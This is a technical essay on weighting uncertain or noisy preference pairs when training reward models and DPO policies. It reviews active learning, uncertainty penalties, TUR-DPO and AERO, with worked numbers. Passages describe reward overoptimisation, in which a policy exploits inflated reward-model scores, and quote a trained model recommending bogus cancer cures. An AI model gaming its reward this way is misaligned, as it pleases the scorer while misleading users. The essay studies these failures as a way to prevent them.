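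## Why pairs the model is unsure about can be the most informative

Label noise gives little reason to down-weight a pair just because the reward model cannot predict its label. Down-weighting such pairs can also lose the data the model would learn most from. A label is useful to the extent that it is expected to change the model's estimate of the reward. That change is largest where plausible reward models disagree, and a low weight prevents most of it.

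### What a label is worth

Suppose two reward models are equally plausible given the data so far. In the eviction pair, one gives a probability of 0.95 to the answer that housing lawyers prefer, and the other gives it 0.05. The entropy over the two models is 0.693 nats. A lawyer then labels the pair, choosing that answer. By Bayes' rule, the first model now has a probability of 0.95, and the entropy falls by 0.495 nats to 0.199. On the running-routine pair, where both models predict 0.5, either label would leave them equally plausible.

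A per-pair weight multiplies the logarithm of the likelihood, so a weight of 0.2 raises the likelihood to the power 0.2. With that weight, the lawyer's label would raise the first model's probability from 50% to only 64% and remove 0.04 of the entropy, about 8% as much as the unweighted label. A confidence weight would be zero here, so the label would have no effect.

Houlsby and colleagues define the value of a label in this way, as the expected fall in the entropy of the model's parameters $\theta$, averaged over the two possible labels $y$. Calculating it directly would mean updating the model twice for every candidate pair, but they show that it equals a quantity that needs only predictions:

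$$H[\theta] - \mathbb{E}_y\,H[\theta \mid y] \;=\; H[y] - \mathbb{E}_\theta\,H[y \mid \theta].$$

The right-hand side is the mutual information from the entropy split, so this mutual information is also the expected value of labeling a pair. A pair is informative when this value is high.

When the models' margins for a pair differ only slightly, the value is approximately

$$\tfrac12\,p(1-p)\,s^2,$$

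where $p$ is the average prediction and $s$ is the spread of the margins. For the running-routine pair this gives 0.006, and for the home-address pair, where the models are almost certain, it gives 0.00005. Neither label is worth much.

In the formula, a label is more valuable when $p(1-p)$ or $s$ is larger. But a confidence weight is lowest where $p(1-p)$ is largest, and a weight such as $1/(1+s)$ is lowest where $s$ is largest.

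### A thousand pairs and ten

Suppose that the reward is a weighted sum of two features of a response, its friendliness and its correct use of legal dates. Before training, the weight of each feature is uncertain, with a variance of 1. In a thousand pairs the two responses differ by one unit of friendliness, and in ten they differ by one unit of legal correctness. Each pair adds 0.25 units of precision, which is the inverse of variance, to its own feature. (That is the amount when the prediction is near one half.) If all $n$ pairs for a feature have the weight $w$, its standard deviation after training is

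$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + 0.25\,w\,n}}.$$

This is the uncertainty that a model would report if it counted a pair with weight 0.2 as a fifth of an observation. The typical error of the estimate can be smaller. If the labels are sound, its root mean square, averaged over the possible true values, is

$$\frac{\sqrt{1 + 0.25\,w^2 n}}{1 + 0.25\,w\,n}.$$

| | Friendliness (1,000 pairs) | Legal dates (10 pairs) |
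|---|---|---|
| Reported standard deviation, weight 1 | 0.06 | 0.53 |
| Reported standard deviation, weight 0.2 | 0.14 | 0.82 |
| Typical error, weight 1 | 0.063 | 0.53 |
| Typical error, weight 0.2 | 0.065 | 0.70 |

The low weight barely harms the friendliness estimate, because a thousand labels outweigh the starting belief even when each counts for a fifth. The estimate for legal dates stays closer to zero, where it started, because ten labels at that weight are too few to outweigh the starting belief. In practice the difference would be larger, because weighting by uncertainty would lower the weight of only the legal pairs.

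The harm arises because the ten labels compete with the starting belief. In a neural reward model, they compete with the starting parameters, which training has a limited number of steps to change, and with the everyday conversations that make up the rest of the dataset.

### How a region stays uncertain

Developers can recalculate weights as the model learns, but a low weight may keep the model's uncertainty high, which in turn keeps the weight low. Suppose a pair gets a weight of 0.2 while the standard deviation of its feature is above 0.6, and a weight of 1 otherwise. The standard deviations for friendliness and legal dates both start at 1, so every pair starts with the low weight. After one round of training, the standard deviation for friendliness has fallen to 0.14, and its pairs get full weight from then on. The one for legal dates has fallen only to 0.82, so the ten legal pairs keep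 the low weight in every later round.

If the same ten labels had started at full weight, they would have brought the standard deviation down to 0.53, and the rule would have left them at full weight. The outcome depends only on the starting weight. The developer would need 36 legal pairs before the rule stopped assigning the low weight, but eight would have been enough if they had counted fully from the start.

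A smoother weighting rule does less damage. With a weight of $1/(1+s)$, the legal pairs settle at a weight of 0.61 and a standard deviation of 0.63. Delaying the down-weighting also helps. In AERO, Singhal and colleagues left their ambiguity filter off until the networks had some labels to learn from.

### Ties that teach something

A near-tie might seem safe to drop, since its label is close to a coin toss. But some ties carry far more information than others. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, use Fisher information, which measures how precisely a label pins down a model's parameters. If the reward is a weighted sum of features and $\Delta$ lists the differences between the two responses' features, one pair contributes

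$$p(1-p)\,\Delta\Delta^\top.$$

The size of this contribution is $p(1-p)$ times the squared length of $\Delta$. It is small when the comparison is lopsided. Shen and colleagues give the example of a chess champion playing a beginner, where we learn little about either player from the result. It is also small when the two responses are nearly the same.

Suppose the features are accuracy and readability, each with a true weight of 1. In one pair the differences are (0.1, −0.1), so the responses are almost identical. In another they are (2, −2), so one response is much more accurate but much harder to read. Both margins are zero, so people split evenly on both pairs. The information is 0.25 × 0.02 = 0.005 for the narrow pair and 0.25 × 8 = 2 for the wide one, which is 400 times as much.

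If the true weights were 1.5 for accuracy and 0.5 for readability, people would choose the accurate response 88% of the time in the wide pair but only 52% of the time in the narrow pair. An even split is therefore good evidence that people value the two features equally if it occurs on the wide pair, but on the narrow pair it is compatible with almost any weights. With a hundred labels on each kind of pair, the standard error of the difference between the two weights would be 0.1 from the wide pairs and 2 from the narrow ones.

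A confidence weight would remove both pairs once the model had learned to predict 0.5 for them. Removing the wide pair is a mistake until the model has enough evidence of the trade-off from elsewhere, even though the randomness in the pair's label is entirely aleatoric. However, ties alone can't distinguish weights of 5 and 5 from weights of 1 and 1, because both would produce even splits, so the model also needs pairs with a clear winner.

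*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) proves a related result about learning people's preferences by observing their decisions. Its example is an emergency doctor who treats a patient for a heart attack whenever its probability is at least $c$. The threshold $c$ reflects how the doctor weighs needless treatment against a missed heart attack. If every patient clearly is or clearly isn't having a heart attack, all sensible thresholds lead to the same decisions, so $c$ can't be inferred no matter how many decisions are observed.

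Close cases make the threshold visible. If $p_c$ is the density of cases near the threshold, then

$$\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{p_c\,\epsilon}$$

observed decisions are enough to estimate $c$ to within $\epsilon$ with probability $1-\delta$. When the probabilities that doctors face are spread evenly from 0 to 1, 74 decisions are enough to find $c$ to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. If close cases are a tenth as common, the number rises to 738.

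In this result, the doctor is unsure whether the patient is having a heart attack. This is different from randomness in the label, since the doctor always makes the same decision on the same evidence, and from uncertainty in a reward model. The theorem supports the point about wide ties, that close trade-offs reveal values that easy choices don't, but it doesn't show that noisy labels are useful.

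### Evidence from choosing which pairs to label

Most experiments on informative pairs come from active learning, in which an algorithm chooses which pairs people label. If the information argument is right, a model trained on informative pairs should need fewer labels.

*Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (Melo, Tigas and colleagues, 2024) tested this on about 93,000 human-labeled pairs of TL;DR summaries. The reward model was an ensemble of small networks on a frozen language model, and each round added 320 labels. Choosing the pairs with the highest mutual information worked no better than choosing at random, much as Gleave and Irving had found on the same data.

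Melo and colleagues blame redundancy. Mutual information scores each pair as if it were the only one the developer would label, so a batch of high-scoring pairs can provide nearly the same information many times. Only about 70% of the prompts in each batch were distinct. They therefore added a term that favours prompts in thinly covered parts of the language model's feature space. With both terms, the model needed 33% fewer labels than with random selection to predict held-out TL;DR preferences equally well, and 68% fewer to predict preferences between summaries of news articles, which it had not trained on. The reduction on TL;DR was 31% to 33% with language models of up to 140 billion parameters.

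The method's ablations are more relevant to weighting. Removing the mutual information term made the method worse, so variety alone does not explain the savings. Replacing mutual information with total predictive uncertainty also made it much worse. Melo and colleagues expected this because annotators in such datasets agree only 60% to 75% of the time, so a rule based on total uncertainty selects pairs that are merely noisy. A confidence weight uses the same total uncertainty, but gives less weight to pairs where it is high.

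Shen and colleagues avoid redundancy by scoring a whole batch at once. They add up the Fisher information matrices of the pairs in each batch and choose the batch whose total has the largest determinant, which favours pairs that inform the model about different features. In a comparison of eight selection rules on three language models of 2 to 8 billion parameters, this rule and a version that also counts the pairs already labelled beat the others and gave steadier results. The rules they beat included choosing the pairs with predictions closest to one half and choosing those with the largest predicted margins, which a confidence weight would favour. However, other reward models supplied all the labels, so the result does not show how the rules perform when human annotators disagree.

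In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, Zhou and Biyik (2026) compared three rules for selecting pairs in simulated robot-control tasks: mutual information, entropy, and the variance of the predictions. They tested each rule with five ways of representing a reward model's uncertainty. With 60 comparisons per task and simulated labels, only mutual information did at least as well as random choice with all five. With labels from a crowd of people, none of the five methods predicted the preferences well, which they attribute to differences between annotators. The reward models in the main experiments had only two layers of 64 units.

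### Choosing a label and weighting one

None of these experiments changes the weight of a label the developer already has. Choosing which pairs to label is a different decision from weighting existing labels, and a pair's value affects each decision differently.

Mutual information averages over both possible labels for a pair, so a developer with a limited budget can use it to choose which labels to pay for. Once a pair has been labelled, Bayes' rule gives the label a weight of 1 if the model describes the noise correctly. An informative label already changes the model's beliefs more than an uninformative one. The lawyer's label, for example, moved one model from 50% to 95% without any extra weight.

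The argument therefore supports keeping informative pairs at full weight, but not raising them above it. If the developer gave the ten legal pairs a weight of 5, each label would count as five independent, matching labels. The reported standard deviation would fall from 0.53 to 0.27, while the typical error would rise from 0.53 to 0.59.

Shen and colleagues weight each pair's Fisher information, but the weight only shows whether the pair is sent to annotators (1) or not (0). A developer who has to shrink a labelled dataset to save computing time also chooses among pairs, but already has their labels. Houlsby and colleagues discuss an earlier method for this task, the informative vector machine, which measures how much each recorded label narrows the model's beliefs. Their own method has to use the expected narrowing because it doesn't have the labels yet.

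### Training on pairs with small margins

Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, study labels developers already have. They use UltraFeedback, where language models rated each response, and define a pair's margin as the difference between its two ratings. About half of the pairs have a margin below 1. They trained LLaMA-3-8B with DPO separately on three sets of 5,000 pairs, each from a different margin range. The model did best after training on the largest margins and worst on the smallest.

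On their face, the poor results support giving doubtful pairs low weights. Pang and colleagues attribute them to a problem with DPO's loss, which depends only on the difference between the two responses' log-probabilities. Training can therefore widen that difference while making both responses less likely. The risk appears greatest when the responses are nearly the same.

The paper proposes training with DPO on most of the data, from large margins to small, and then using supervised fine-tuning on the 7,387 pairs with the smallest margins. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce the chosen response and ignores the rejected one. The table compares this method with ordinary DPO, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. The paper reports two win rates on Arena-Hard, another benchmark of open-ended requests.

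| Win rate (%) | LLaMA-3-8B, DPO | LLaMA-3-8B, mixed | Mistral-7B, DPO | Mistral-7B, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length | 9.4 | 14.4 | 5.1 | 7.7 |
| AlpacaEval 2, uncorrected | 16.8 | 36.7 | 4.7 | 6.7 |
| Arena-Hard, first figure | 20.4 | 16.6 | 10.0 | 10.2 |
| Arena-Hard, second figure | 31.2 | 26.3 | 15.0 | 20.5 |

The sorting accounts for part of the gain. Compared with dropping the small-margin pairs, fine-tuning on them raised the length-corrected win rate and lowered the uncorrected one only slightly. The pairs were therefore worth keeping, but the model benefited from having a good answer to imitate. Supervised fine-tuning doesn't use the comparison, so this gain is little evidence of whether the preference label was informative.

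In a further experiment, Pang and colleagues moved more pairs from DPO to supervised fine-tuning. The length-corrected win rate fell to 6.5% with 18,653 pairs and 3.8% with 30,653, both below ordinary DPO. The model may have been learning something from the preference labels on those additional pairs, but too much fine-tuning could also have lowered the win rate.

Pairs with a small difference in ratings also vary in how much their responses differ. Two almost identical answers can have the same rating, and so can an accurate but dense answer and a readable but imprecise one. Fisher information is low for the first pair and high for the second. Splitting the small-margin pairs by how different their responses are would show whether DPO fails on both kinds.

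### Wrong labels where data are sparse

A wrong label distorts an estimate most when there are few other labels to offset it. In the two-feature example, reversing one label shifts the estimate for legal dates by about 0.29 and the estimate for friendliness by about 0.004. Giving the legal pairs a weight of 0.2 reduces the shift for legal dates to 0.13, so caution about a region with few labels looks reasonable.

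But the low weight also halves the effect of every correct label. If annotators reverse 20% of labels at random, the same approximation gives a typical error for legal dates of 0.73 at full weight and 0.83 at a weight of 0.2. If they reverse 40%, the errors are 0.97 and 0.96, while a model that ignored the labels would have an error of 1. Random mistakes at ordinary rates therefore do not justify a low weight here. A low weight helps only when mistakes are so frequent that the model can learn almost nothing from the labels.

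Full weight can do harm when the labels are all wrong in the same way. If crowd workers labelled the ten legal pairs and all of them counted from the date printed on the notice, full weight would teach the model the wrong rule faster. This is a realistic worry, because subjects that are rare in a dataset are often specialised ones that general annotators know little about. A low weight would limit the damage without correcting the labels. Asking a housing lawyer to relabel just ten pairs would be cheap and would show whether they deserve full weight.

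### When noise looks informative

Methods that look for informative examples can select mislabeled ones instead. Park, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Data Pruning under Label Noise via Maximizing Re-labeling Accuracy*, show how severe this problem can be, using a version of CIFAR-10N, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, in which about 40% of the labels are wrong. The researchers used various rules to select a fifth of the images, then trained a classifier on each subset with a method that tries to correct wrong labels during training.

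| Rule for keeping images | Uses the recorded label? | Wrong labels in the subset | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | No | about 40% | 81.9% |
| Smallest loss | Yes | 0.8% | 78.8% |
| Widest coverage of the feature space | No | 40.0% | 81.9% |
| Smallest gap between the two likeliest classes | No | 54.6% | 45.7% |
| Largest gradient | Yes | 91.5% | 15.4% |

Keeping the images with the largest gradients produced a subset that was almost entirely mislabeled, and a classifier little better than guessing. A wrong label on a clear image produces a large loss, which the rule mistakes for a sign that the image is informative. Keeping the images with the smallest losses removed nearly all the mislabeled ones but still worked slightly worse than choosing images at random. Park and colleagues explain that the images kept this way are too easy to help much. These results come from classification,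 so the size of the effects may differ for preference pairs.

The same confusion can arise with preferences. In the pair about studying for a test, the recorded label favours "That's a tough one.", but ten reward models all score the other response higher. The ordinary loss pulls on that pair with a strength of 0.997, close to the maximum, yet by the approximation above its label had an expected value of only 0.0008. A developer who judged pairs by their loss would rank this one among the most informative in the dataset, although the annotator most likely made a mistake.

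Mutual information avoids this error because it does not depend on which response the annotator chose, but it can still favour pairs that are not worth learning from. Melo and colleagues warn that the part of their method that seeks out unfamiliar prompts might favour nonsensical ones. Reward models could likewise disagree strongly about two responses that no user would ever see. Houlsby and colleagues offer a partial remedy, which is to count only information about the parameters that matter. For a reward model, the practical equivalent would be to estimate how much a label would change its scores for the kinds of response the policy produces.

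## Methods that penalise, combine or separate the two uncertainties

Pessimism about uncertain responses makes most sense after the developer has fitted the reward model and starts optimising a policy against it. Optimisation pushes the policy towards the responses that score highest, and those scores are often mistaken. Pessimism lowers a response's reward in proportion to the uncertainty about it, so optimisation favours these mistakenly high-scoring responses less.

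### Pessimism against a fixed reward model

Suppose a policy can answer the tenant's question about her eviction notice in a hundred ways. Ninety answers are conversational, like most of the training data, and have a true reward of 0. The reward model scores them with a typical error of 0.2. The other ten cite statutes, which is rare in the training data, and have a true reward of −0.5. The reward model's typical error on these is 1.

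If the errors follow a bell curve, a statute-citing answer gets the highest score more than 80% of the time, even though those answers are worse. Subtracting one standard deviation of its own error from each score puts a conversational answer first about 70% of the time, and subtracting two raises that to about 95%. The penalty works because a policy repeatedly produces responses that are overestimated, which does more harm than leaving underestimated ones unused.

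Houliston, Pace and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization*, give the standard form. If $u(x,y)$ is the uncertainty about a response's reward, the developer replaces $r$ with $r - u$, and the best policy becomes

$$\pi(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)-u(x,y)}{\beta}\Big).$$

With $\beta = 0.5$, one extra point of uncertainty makes a response about seven times less likely relative to the others.

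In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested two conservative rewards: the lowest score in an ensemble, and the average score minus a multiple of the variance. Using these to pick the best of several sampled responses almost eliminated overoptimisation, in which the reward model's score keeps rising while true quality falls. In reinforcement learning, they reduced overoptimisation and worked best with a small penalty for diverging from the reference model. The results held when a quarter of the training labels were wrong.

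Later work found that a penalty based on disagreement cannot discourage an error that all the models share, such as the preference for lists in Eisenstein and colleagues' ensembles.

### Why fitting the reward model is different

During reward-model training, the two responses come from a fixed dataset and a person supplies the label. The label can correct an overestimate as easily as an underestimate, so the usual reason for pessimism, that overestimates do more harm than underestimates, doesn't apply.

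Caution when training the reward model can make policy optimisation more dangerous. If housing lawyers compare statute-citing answers with conversational ones, training on their labels will lower the inflated scores. If a developer gives those pairs a low weight because the reward model's scores for them are uncertain, the inflated scores remain and the policy can learn to exploit them.

The low weight also makes a later uncertainty penalty larger. In the earlier example with two features, the standard deviation for the value of correct dates was 0.53 after ten legal pairs at full weight, and 0.82 when those pairs had a weight of 0.2. A penalty of one standard deviation would then subtract 0.82 points for every unit of legal correctness instead of 0.53. Fitting the reward model with full weights and penalising uncertainty afterwards avoids both problems.

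DPO is harder because it has no separate policy-optimisation stage after reward learning. Its margin is both the estimated difference in reward and a measure of how far the policy has moved from the reference model. A low weight on an uncertain pair keeps the policy close to the reference model, as pessimism would, but only because the label has little influence. Staying close isn't safe if the reference model usually counts the tenant's days from the wrong date.

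### Uncertainty-Penalized DPO

Houliston and colleagues add a pessimistic penalty to DPO to address mislabelled and ambiguous pairs. Ordinary DPO updates most strongly on pairs whose label the policy contradicts, so it can overfit to wrong labels, and the penalty is meant to weaken those updates. However, they measure uncertainty as the spread of scores across an ensemble of five reward models. This spread is small when the models agree, even if they agree that a pair is a near-tie or that its label is wrong.

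Their first penalty follows from substituting $r - u$ into the derivation of DPO. If the annotator preferred the first response, the loss is

$$-\log\sigma\big(m + u_1 - u_2\big),$$

and it pulls on the margin with a strength of $\sigma(-m-u_1+u_2)$. At a margin of 0, ordinary DPO pulls with a strength of 0.50. If the preferred response is more uncertain by 1.5, the pull falls to 0.18. If the rejected response is more uncertain by 1.5, it rises to 0.82. Equal uncertainties cancel, however large they are.

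This method applies pessimism to individual responses without down-weighting the pair. Suppose 80% of labels favour the first response, and its uncertainty is higher by 1, so $u_1 - u_2 = 1$. Training settles where $m + 1$ equals the log-odds of 1.39, which leaves the policy's margin $m$ at 0.39. Training still fits $m + u_1 - u_2$ to the reward difference using fully weighted labels, so only the policy is cautious. This is sensible for a method that has to learn the reward and train the policy at the same time.

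The second penalty, which Houliston and colleagues prefer, multiplies the reward by $e^{-u/\tau}$, where $\tau$ sets the strength. Write $\hat r_i = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i\mid x)}$ for the reward that DPO implicitly assigns to response $i$, and $c_i = e^{u_i/\tau}$. The loss becomes

$$-\log\sigma\big(c_1\hat r_1 - c_2\hat r_2\big),$$

and its gradient is

$$-\,\sigma\big(-(c_1\hat r_1 - c_2\hat r_2)\big)\,\big(c_1\nabla\hat r_1 - c_2\nabla\hat r_2\big).$$

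At the start of training, this penalty strengthens the gradient for uncertain samples, although the abstract describes the penalties as weakening it. The policy equals the reference model at that point, so both implicit rewards are zero and the first factor is 0.5 for every pair. The factors $c_1$ and $c_2$ are greater than 1 whenever there is any uncertainty, so the most uncertain pairs get the largest updates.

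The table shows the pull on the margin when both responses have the same factor $c$. At the paper's middle setting, $c$ is 1.3 for a response with average uncertainty.

| Current margin | Ordinary DPO | c = 1.3 | c = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.95 | 1.27 | 2.00 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.005 |

With $c = 1.3$, the update is smaller than under ordinary DPO only once the margin exceeds about 1.1, when the policy has already learned the label. If a pair is mislabelled and the policy contradicts the label, with a margin of −3, the update towards the wrong label is larger than under ordinary DPO. The pessimism appears only in the margin at which training settles. If 80% of labels favour one response, that margin is 1.39 under ordinary DPO, 1.07 with $c = 1.3$ and 0.69 with $c = 2$.

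Another drawback of multiplication is that it moves rewards towards zero instead of down. Multiplying by 1/1.3 changes a reward of 2 to 1.54 but a reward of −2 to −1.54, so uncertainty makes a bad response look better. Comparisons don't determine where zero lies on the reward scale, so the size and even the direction of the penalty depend on an arbitrary choice.

### What the penalties achieved

Houliston and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Medium (355 million parameters) on HH-RLHF and scored its responses with the same ensemble that supplied the uncertainties. They also tried a third penalty, which adds $u_1 + u_2$ to the margin and so weakens the update on every uncertain pair. The table gives average scores at the middle strength, with standard errors of about 0.01. The last column covers the 50 prompts whose original responses had the most uncertain scores.

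| Responses from | All 500 prompts | 50 most uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The dataset (preferred responses) | 0.306 | −0.350 |
| Model before preference training | −0.026 | −0.253 |
| Ordinary DPO | −0.001 | −0.271 |
| Difference penalty | 0.021 | −0.292 |
| Multiplicative penalty | 0.099 | −0.083 |
| Sum penalty | 0.042 | −0.349 |

The multiplicative penalty did best, and the sum penalty, which is the most similar to a low confidence weight, did worst on the uncertain prompts. This ordering fits the argument that uncertain pairs can be informative. But the sum penalty's result on those prompts improved from −0.559 to −0.289 as the penalty became stronger, when it should have worsened if weaker updates were the cause.

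A larger step size may explain part of the multiplicative penalty's success. The researchers trained low-rank adapters for one pass over the data with a learning rate of at most 10⁻⁶, so many margins may have stayed near zero, where this penalty enlarges the update. They tuned ordinary DPO's learning rate only by factors of ten, so they did not test a rate 30% higher.

The experiments may hardly have tested the difference penalty. For one table of uncertainties, the researchers turned each pair's two scores into probabilities that add up to one, so the two probabilities have exactly the same spread. The printed averages for preferred and rejected responses agree to nine decimal places. If training used those values, $u_1 - u_2$ was zero for every pair and the loss was ordinary DPO's. But an example elsewhere in the paper gives the two responses different spreads, 0.249 and 0.246, so it isn't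 clear which values the training used.

The ensemble's scores are not very reliable. It picked the preferred response for about two-thirds of test pairs. On the uncertain prompts, it scored responses from the model before preference training higher than the ones people had preferred. In one printed example, a user asks which herbs can cure cancer. The preferred response in the dataset warns against trying and scores 0.648. A response from a model trained with the difference penalty recommends supplements including "Lampshade" and "Claudia" and scores 3.125. The spread on this second response is 0.272, about the same as on the first, so the penalty would have done almost nothing to discourage it.

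Houliston and colleagues also derive a penalty that does respond to wrong labels, although they report no scores for it. If $\bar r_1$ and $\bar r_2$ are the ensemble's average scores, with the preferred response first, it adds a multiple of

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\bar r_2-\bar r_1}{\sqrt{u_1^2+u_2^2}}\right)$$

to the margin, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative bell curve. This is the estimated probability that the rejected response is really the better one. If we treat the denominator as the spread of the margin, the value is close to 1 for the pair about studying for a test, 0.495 for the running-routine pair and close to 0 for the pair about a home address. It would weaken the update most on the label that is most likely wrong. But it would also do so when a poorly trained ensemble confidently contradicts a housing lawyer.

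### TUR-DPO

*TUR-DPO* (Abas, Daneshfar and colleagues, 2026) measures two kinds of uncertainty and adds them together. For each response, it extracts a small graph of the claims and the links between them three times, with slightly different prompts or sampling settings. The epistemic term $u_e$ is the variance of a score for the graph's structure plus a measure of how much the three graphs differ. A verifier model gives each claim a probability of being correct, and the aleatoric term $u_a$ is the average entropy of those probabilities after a little smoothing.

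With $\bar u$ as the average of $u$ over the two responses, the default weight is

$$u = \lambda_e u_e + \lambda_a u_a, \qquad w = \min\!\Big(1,\ \max\!\big(0.05,\ \tfrac{1.2}{1+\bar u}\big)\Big).$$

If the two terms count equally, a pair with $u_e = 0.7$ and $u_a = 0$ gets a weight of 0.71, and so does a pair with $u_e = 0$ and $u_a = 0.7$. The method keeps the two kinds of uncertainty separate until it adds them, but the resulting weight doesn't distinguish a pair that needs more data from one that doesn't.

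The aleatoric and epistemic terms do not quite measure what their names suggest. If a verifier gives a claim about eviction law a probability of one half, that usually reflects missing knowledge rather than chance, since a fact-checker could settle whether the claim is correct. The epistemic term measures how stable the extraction is. Collecting more preference labels would not change it, because the labels do not train the extractor. A pair could also divide annotators evenly even when its graphs are perfectly stable and the verifier is sure about its claims.

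The weight has a modest effect in practice. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the median pair had a weight of 0.69. The method also adds a shaped reward to the DPO margin. This reward is higher for accurate claims and well-connected reasoning, and is reduced by a multiple of $u$. Abas and colleagues trained models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and tested each part separately. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

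| Version | GSM8K | Open questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 58.7 | 41.8 |
| Weight only | 58.9 | 42.1 |
| Shaped reward only | 60.3 | 43.4 |
| Both | 62.8 | 45.1 |

The weight alone improved GSM8K by 0.2 points, or about three of the 1,319 test questions. Adding it to the shaped reward gained 2.5 points. The two may therefore work better together, though sampling error on a test of this size is more than one point.

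No experiment removes only the epistemic or only the aleatoric term. The closest comparison varies the number of graphs the method extracts from each response. With one graph, the epistemic term must be zero because there are no other graphs to differ from it. The method scored 61.7 on GSM8K with one graph and 62.8 with three. If the difference is real, the epistemic term adds about one point.

### The random-flip test

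To test the method on noisy labels, Abas and colleagues reversed a random share of the GSM8K preferences.

| Labels reversed | DPO | TUR-DPO | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58.7 | 62.8 | 4.1 |
| 10% | 56.2 | 60.9 | 4.7 |
| 20% | 47.6 | 55.9 | 8.3 |
| 30% | 42.1 | 51.3 | 9.2 |

With 20% of labels reversed, TUR-DPO kept 89% of its original score and DPO kept 81%. Abas and colleagues conclude that the uncertainty weight reduces the influence of mislabelled pairs. They call the scores win rates, although the first row of their table repeats the exact-match scores.

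The weight cannot have singled out the reversed pairs in this test, because it depends on the average uncertainty of the two responses, and swapping the labels "preferred" and "rejected" does not change that average. A random flip therefore leaves a pair's weight unchanged, and reversed pairs have the same average weight as the others. Like any weight that treats both labels equally, this one cannot move the optimum back to where it would be with clean labels.

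The shaped reward does change sign when a label flips, so it is the more likely source of the robustness. But in the printed formula, it has the wrong sign for this purpose. The loss is $-w\log\sigma(m+\gamma\Delta r)$, where $\Delta r$ is the shaped reward of the preferred response minus that of the other. Adding a positive term to the margin lowers the margin that the policy itself has to learn, as in the difference penalty above.

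With $\gamma = 1$, a margin of 0, and two responses whose shaped rewards differ by 1 in favour of the better one, a correct label pulls towards the better response with a strength of 0.27, and a flipped label pulls away from it with a strength of 0.73. If 20% of labels are flipped, the net pull towards the better response is only 0.07, compared with 0.30 for ordinary DPO. Subtracting the shaped reward instead would raise the net pull to 0.53. That would fit the reported results much better, so the printed formula may contain a sign error.

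Random flips also don't test epistemic uncertainty, because they add the same amount of label noise to every kind of pair without changing the responses or the model's familiarity with them. A test of the epistemic term would keep the labels correct and vary the data. For instance, the researchers could remove most training pairs on one subject, check whether $u_e$ rises there, and compare models that give the remaining pairs full weight with models that give them low weight. If full weight did better, the term would be lowering the weight of pairs the model needed.

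### AERO

In AERO, Singhal and colleagues treat the two kinds of uncertainty differently. They collect labels where the reward models disagree and leave out pairs that all the models score as nearly even. Prompts with high disagreement therefore have more influence, because they receive real labels.

In each round, the policy generates 20 responses to each of 128 prompts. For each prompt, each of the 20 reward networks votes for the response it scores highest, and the entropy of the votes measures how much the networks disagree. The entropy is 0 if all the networks pick the same response, 0.69 if they split evenly between two, and 3.0 if each picks a different one. The method then divides the prompts into a high-entropy group and a low-entropy group, using the cutoff that best separates the two.

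The method sends prompts in the high group to the labeller, who compares the response that one randomly chosen network scores highest with the response for which the networks' margins vary most. Prompts in the low group get a synthetic label. For these, the method picks the two responses whose average predicted preference is furthest from one half and labels the one the ensemble scores higher as preferred. Both kinds of label train the policy, but only the labeller's labels train the reward networks, so the networks are never trained on their own predictions.

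The table compares AERO with ordinary online DPO and with SEA, the closest earlier method. SEA also uses an ensemble to choose responses, but it does not use the ensemble's disagreement to decide which prompts need a label. Each cell gives the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, followed by the number of labels collected.

| Model | Online DPO | SEA | AERO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | 8.8 (64,000) | 11.5 (45,300) | 11.7 (27,300) |
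| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 12.9 (64,000) | 14.2 (45,300) | 15.3 (31,500) |
| Llama, 8 billion | 40.5 (38,400) | 44.4 (27,300) | 44.4 (18,300) |

AERO matched or beat SEA with 30% to 40% fewer labels. Its lead in quality is clear only for Qwen, and the results for the largest model come from one run. After correction for style, that model did no better on Arena-Hard than before training. AERO also needs more compute than online DPO. Three runs of the smallest model took about 160 GPU-hours with AERO and 67 with online DPO.

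The most useful ablation keeps the number of labels the same but sends random prompts to the labeller. In three runs, AERO had a higher average win rate at every shared label budget, so disagreement did identify prompts whose labels were more useful. AERO may still request too many labels. A single run that sent only the 15% of prompts with the most disagreement reached a 66.2% win rate against the starting model after 10,400 labels, compared with 63.8% to 64.6% after about 27,000 in AERO's own runs. Singhal and colleagues caution that these scores come from the model that supplied the labels, and that more runs are needed.

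Switching off AERO's entropy filter made little difference. Without it, the win rate stayed close to AERO's for most of training and fell slightly behind in the second half, while the policy trained on about 6% more pairs. The experiment was unlikely to show a large benefit from the filter, because the labels came from a fixed reward model and so contained no annotator noise to remove.

The filter can also discard pairs that are worth labelling, even after the networks have had some training. If half the networks give the lawyers' preferred answer on the eviction notice a probability of 0.35 and half give it 0.65, the mean entropy is 0.647, above the limit of 0.6. The method would drop the pair even though the networks disagree about which answer is better and a lawyer could identify the better one.

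The filter might matter more with human annotators than it did here. Each vote records only which response a network ranks first, however small its lead. If a user asks for film recommendations and all 20 responses are about equally good, the votes will be spread across many responses and the prompt will look highly uncertain, even if every network correctly rates the responses as near-ties. The prompt would be selected for labelling because of its high vote entropy, and the filter would prevent the method from paying for a nearly random label.

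Agreement within an ensemble doesn't guarantee a correct label. In one audit of AERO, Singhal and colleagues asked the labeller about all 6,381 pairs that had received synthetic labels. The ensemble largely agreed on these pairs, and the method had chosen the most confident comparison for each prompt. The synthetic label was right for 76.4% of them. Because the labeller's answers contained no annotator noise, the other 1,505 were mistakes by the ensemble. Neither its disagreement nor its entropy had revealed these mistakes, so a weight based on either would have treated the labels as reliable.

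### Discounting rewards for both kinds of uncertainty

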